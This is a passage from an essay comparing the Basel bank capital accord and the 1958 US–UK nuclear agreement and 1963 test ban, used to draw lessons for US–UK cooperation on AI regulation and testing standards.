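| Company loans and shares | £300 million | 100% | £300 million |
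| Total | £1,000 million | | £440 million |

The bank's ratio is 40 divided by 440, or 9.1%, so it passes. If it sells £200 million of government bonds and lends the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to £640 million and its ratio falls to 6.25%. Its total assets have not changed, but it must now find another £11.2 million of capital or make fewer risky loans.

The example also shows what the Japanese concession was worth. With only £30 million of capital, the original bank would have a ratio of 6.8% and fail. If it also had £20 million of unrealised gains on its shares, it could count £9 million of them as capital and reach 8.9%. But it would fail again if share prices fell and the gains disappeared. This happened to many Japanese banks after the Tokyo stock market collapsed in 1990. Salomon Brothers, an American investment bank, estimated that the big Japanese banks' average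 ratio would be 8.1% with the Nikkei share index at 22,500 but only 7.4% at 18,500. The index had been close to 40,000 at the end of 1989.

### How the rule spread

Banks in more than 100 countries were subject to the accord by the late 1990s, though nobody had the power to enforce it, as Quillin notes. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) attributes much of this to reputation. Banks lend to one another constantly but cannot easily tell how sound the borrower is. Once the main financial centres had adopted a standard, banks from countries without it looked riskier. In 1995 the governor of Australia's central bank said that countries that did not follow risked having their banks "perceived as somewhat inferior institutions".

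Adopting the rule was easier than making it work. Tamura found that Japanese regulators applied it leniently through the 1990s. Banks elsewhere learned to meet the ratio without becoming safer. They had to hold as much capital against a loan to a very secure company as against a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to it instead. Banks could also package their safest loans and sell them to investors, which improved their ratio but left them holding the riskier loans. Regulators have revised the accord several times since.

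The system has also outlasted changes in American policy so far. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie asked whether Trump would also withdraw from the next stage of the Basel rules, as he had from other international agreements. She thought global cooperation on bank capital would probably survive even if the United States pulled back, partly because the work is slow and technical.

### A shared problem, or a way to make Japan pay?

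Kapstein saw the accord mainly as an answer to a problem that all the governments shared. As officials learned more about the dangers of linked banking systems, they looked for a way to make banks safer without putting their own banks at a disadvantage, and a common minimum for bank capital let them do that.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, thought American politicians had a more selfish reason. Voters wanted safer banks, but the banks did not want to pay for the change. An international rule let Congress satisfy voters while shifting part of the cost to foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks. On this view, Japan signed because the United States had used its market power to rule out keeping things as they were, not because Japan expected to gain.

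Oatley and Nabors have the better explanation of how the accord began. American regulators turned to Britain after American banks objected to the United States acting alone, and Japan probably would not have offered to change its rules if it had not feared losing access to New York and London.

Their account fits the outcome less well. The Japanese finance ministry wanted stronger rules at home, and Japanese banks were broadly satisfied with the 45% concession. Soaring share prices let them raise some 10 trillion yen of new capital cheaply between 1987 and 1989, and they kept growing. An official at Dai-Ichi Kangyo, the largest, said the bank would use a high ratio in its marketing. The accord hurt Japanese banks badly only after the stock market fell, which the negotiators had not expected.

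British and American power brought Japan into the negotiations, but Japan's size won it a rule its banks could accept, which probably made the accord easier to conclude. Simmons's claim that later talks are "merely splitting hairs" once the dominant financial centres have chosen a rule understates what Japan gained.

### The nuclear partnership, from 1940 to 1958

Britain initially led nuclear weapons research. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. In 1941 Britain gave Washington a scientific report that helped convince American officials the weapon was possible.

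The American project soon outgrew the British one, and by early 1943 the American managers were withholding information from the British. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored cooperation at Quebec that August. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third country, or share information about it with one, without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that the partnership would continue after the war.

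These were secret understandings between leaders, and most members of Congress knew nothing about them. In August 1946 Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Britain had no way to challenge an American law. In 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb in return for a limited technical exchange that produced little.

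Britain therefore built its own weapons, at great expense. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans began to worry that they were losing their technical lead. Dwight Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that he would ask Congress to change the law.

Congress did so in the summer of 1958, but it allowed the fullest exchange only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, and only Britain had. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. It let them exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy an American submarine reactor. An amendment the next year allowed them to trade nuclear materials. They have renewed the agreement repeatedly, and in 2024 they removed the expiry date from the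 part that still had one.

The United States gained from the exchange too. It already based bombers in Britain and was about to send missiles there. And because British scientists had been forced to work alone, they had found some of their own solutions to problems the Americans were working on.

The agreement is among the strongest the two countries have made, but its purpose was to share secrets that both governments wanted to keep from everyone else, so it did not create a rule for other countries. France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, never received the same terms.

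### Britain's part in the 1963 test ban

The 1958 agreement helped Britain support a ban on nuclear testing that other countries could also join. While Britain was designing weapons alone, a ban would have left it far behind. Once it had access to American designs and data, it needed fewer tests, and from 1962 it held them underground in Nevada.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The main obstacle to a ban was inspection, because instruments in other countries could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet government would accept two or three visits a year to suspicious sites, but the Americans wanted at least seven.

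Macmillan kept looking for a way round this. In April 1963 he and John F. Kennedy wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to send senior envoys to Moscow. When the talks opened in July, the three governments left underground tests out of the treaty, so they no longer needed inspections. They finished the text in less than two weeks.

Macmillan's persistence helped bring about the treaty, as did public alarm about radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened the United States and the Soviet Union. The American and Soviet envoys did most of the bargaining in Moscow. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

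### What these cases suggest about AI

**Market power.** London and New York were the two places where an international bank most needed to do business. Had the United States raised its capital requirements alone, some of that business could have moved to London. Britain's agreement prevented this and greatly increased the pressure on Japan. Britain has no such position in AI. The United States does not need British help to control American developers, and a developer can do without British customers. The EU, with its large market and its own AI law, could do more than Britain to keep developers from avoiding an American rule by moving their business abroad.

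When the British and American authorities proposed a bank capital rule in 1987, they already had the legal power to apply it to their own banks. Most of those banks were privately owned, as AI models are and nuclear weapons are not, but regulators could demand their accounts, order them to raise capital and, as a last resort, take away their licences. The two AI institutes cannot impose rules on AI companies, and Washington has not used its export controls to set a common testing standard.

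The 8% figure had little scientific basis, but it worked as a standard because regulators could calculate the ratio from a bank's accounts. AI has no equivalent measure, as the conflicting scores in the Llama exercise showed. The computing power used to train a model is easier to count, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify models for stricter rules. But it is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is, much as a bank's total assets are a poor guide to how risky its loans are.

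A fixed score would also invite the kind of avoidance that weakened the Basel rules, because a developer could train a model to do well on the official test without making it much safer. Governments might do better to start with procedures, such as a minimum testing period or a deadline for reporting serious incidents. Two governments could check whether a developer had followed these procedures and get the same answer, although this would not show whether the model was safe.

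Japan and Britain each had something to trade. Japan accepted higher capital requirements to protect its access to foreign markets, and it won a concession because the other countries needed its banks in the agreement. In 1958 Britain had its own bombs, useful research and military bases. Today its testers and intelligence ties are useful to Washington, but the White House still interrupted AISI's access in 2026. The nuclear case suggests that Washington shares more with an ally that has built the technology itself, which Britain has not done with frontier AI.

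Both agreements met a mutual need. American bank regulators needed a foreign partner to overcome opposition at home, and after Sputnik the American government wanted more help from allied scientists. A serious AI accident could create a similar need. Without such an accident, the United States loses little in the short term by working alone.

The comparison is weakest on competitors. American banks feared Japanese banks, which needed access to New York and London. American AI companies that resist regulation often point to China, which does not depend on Britain and has been working to depend less on the United States. A US–UK rule would not address their complaint unless China accepted it too. As a guide to securing China's agreement, the test ban is closer than the Basel Accord because it had to work between rivals.
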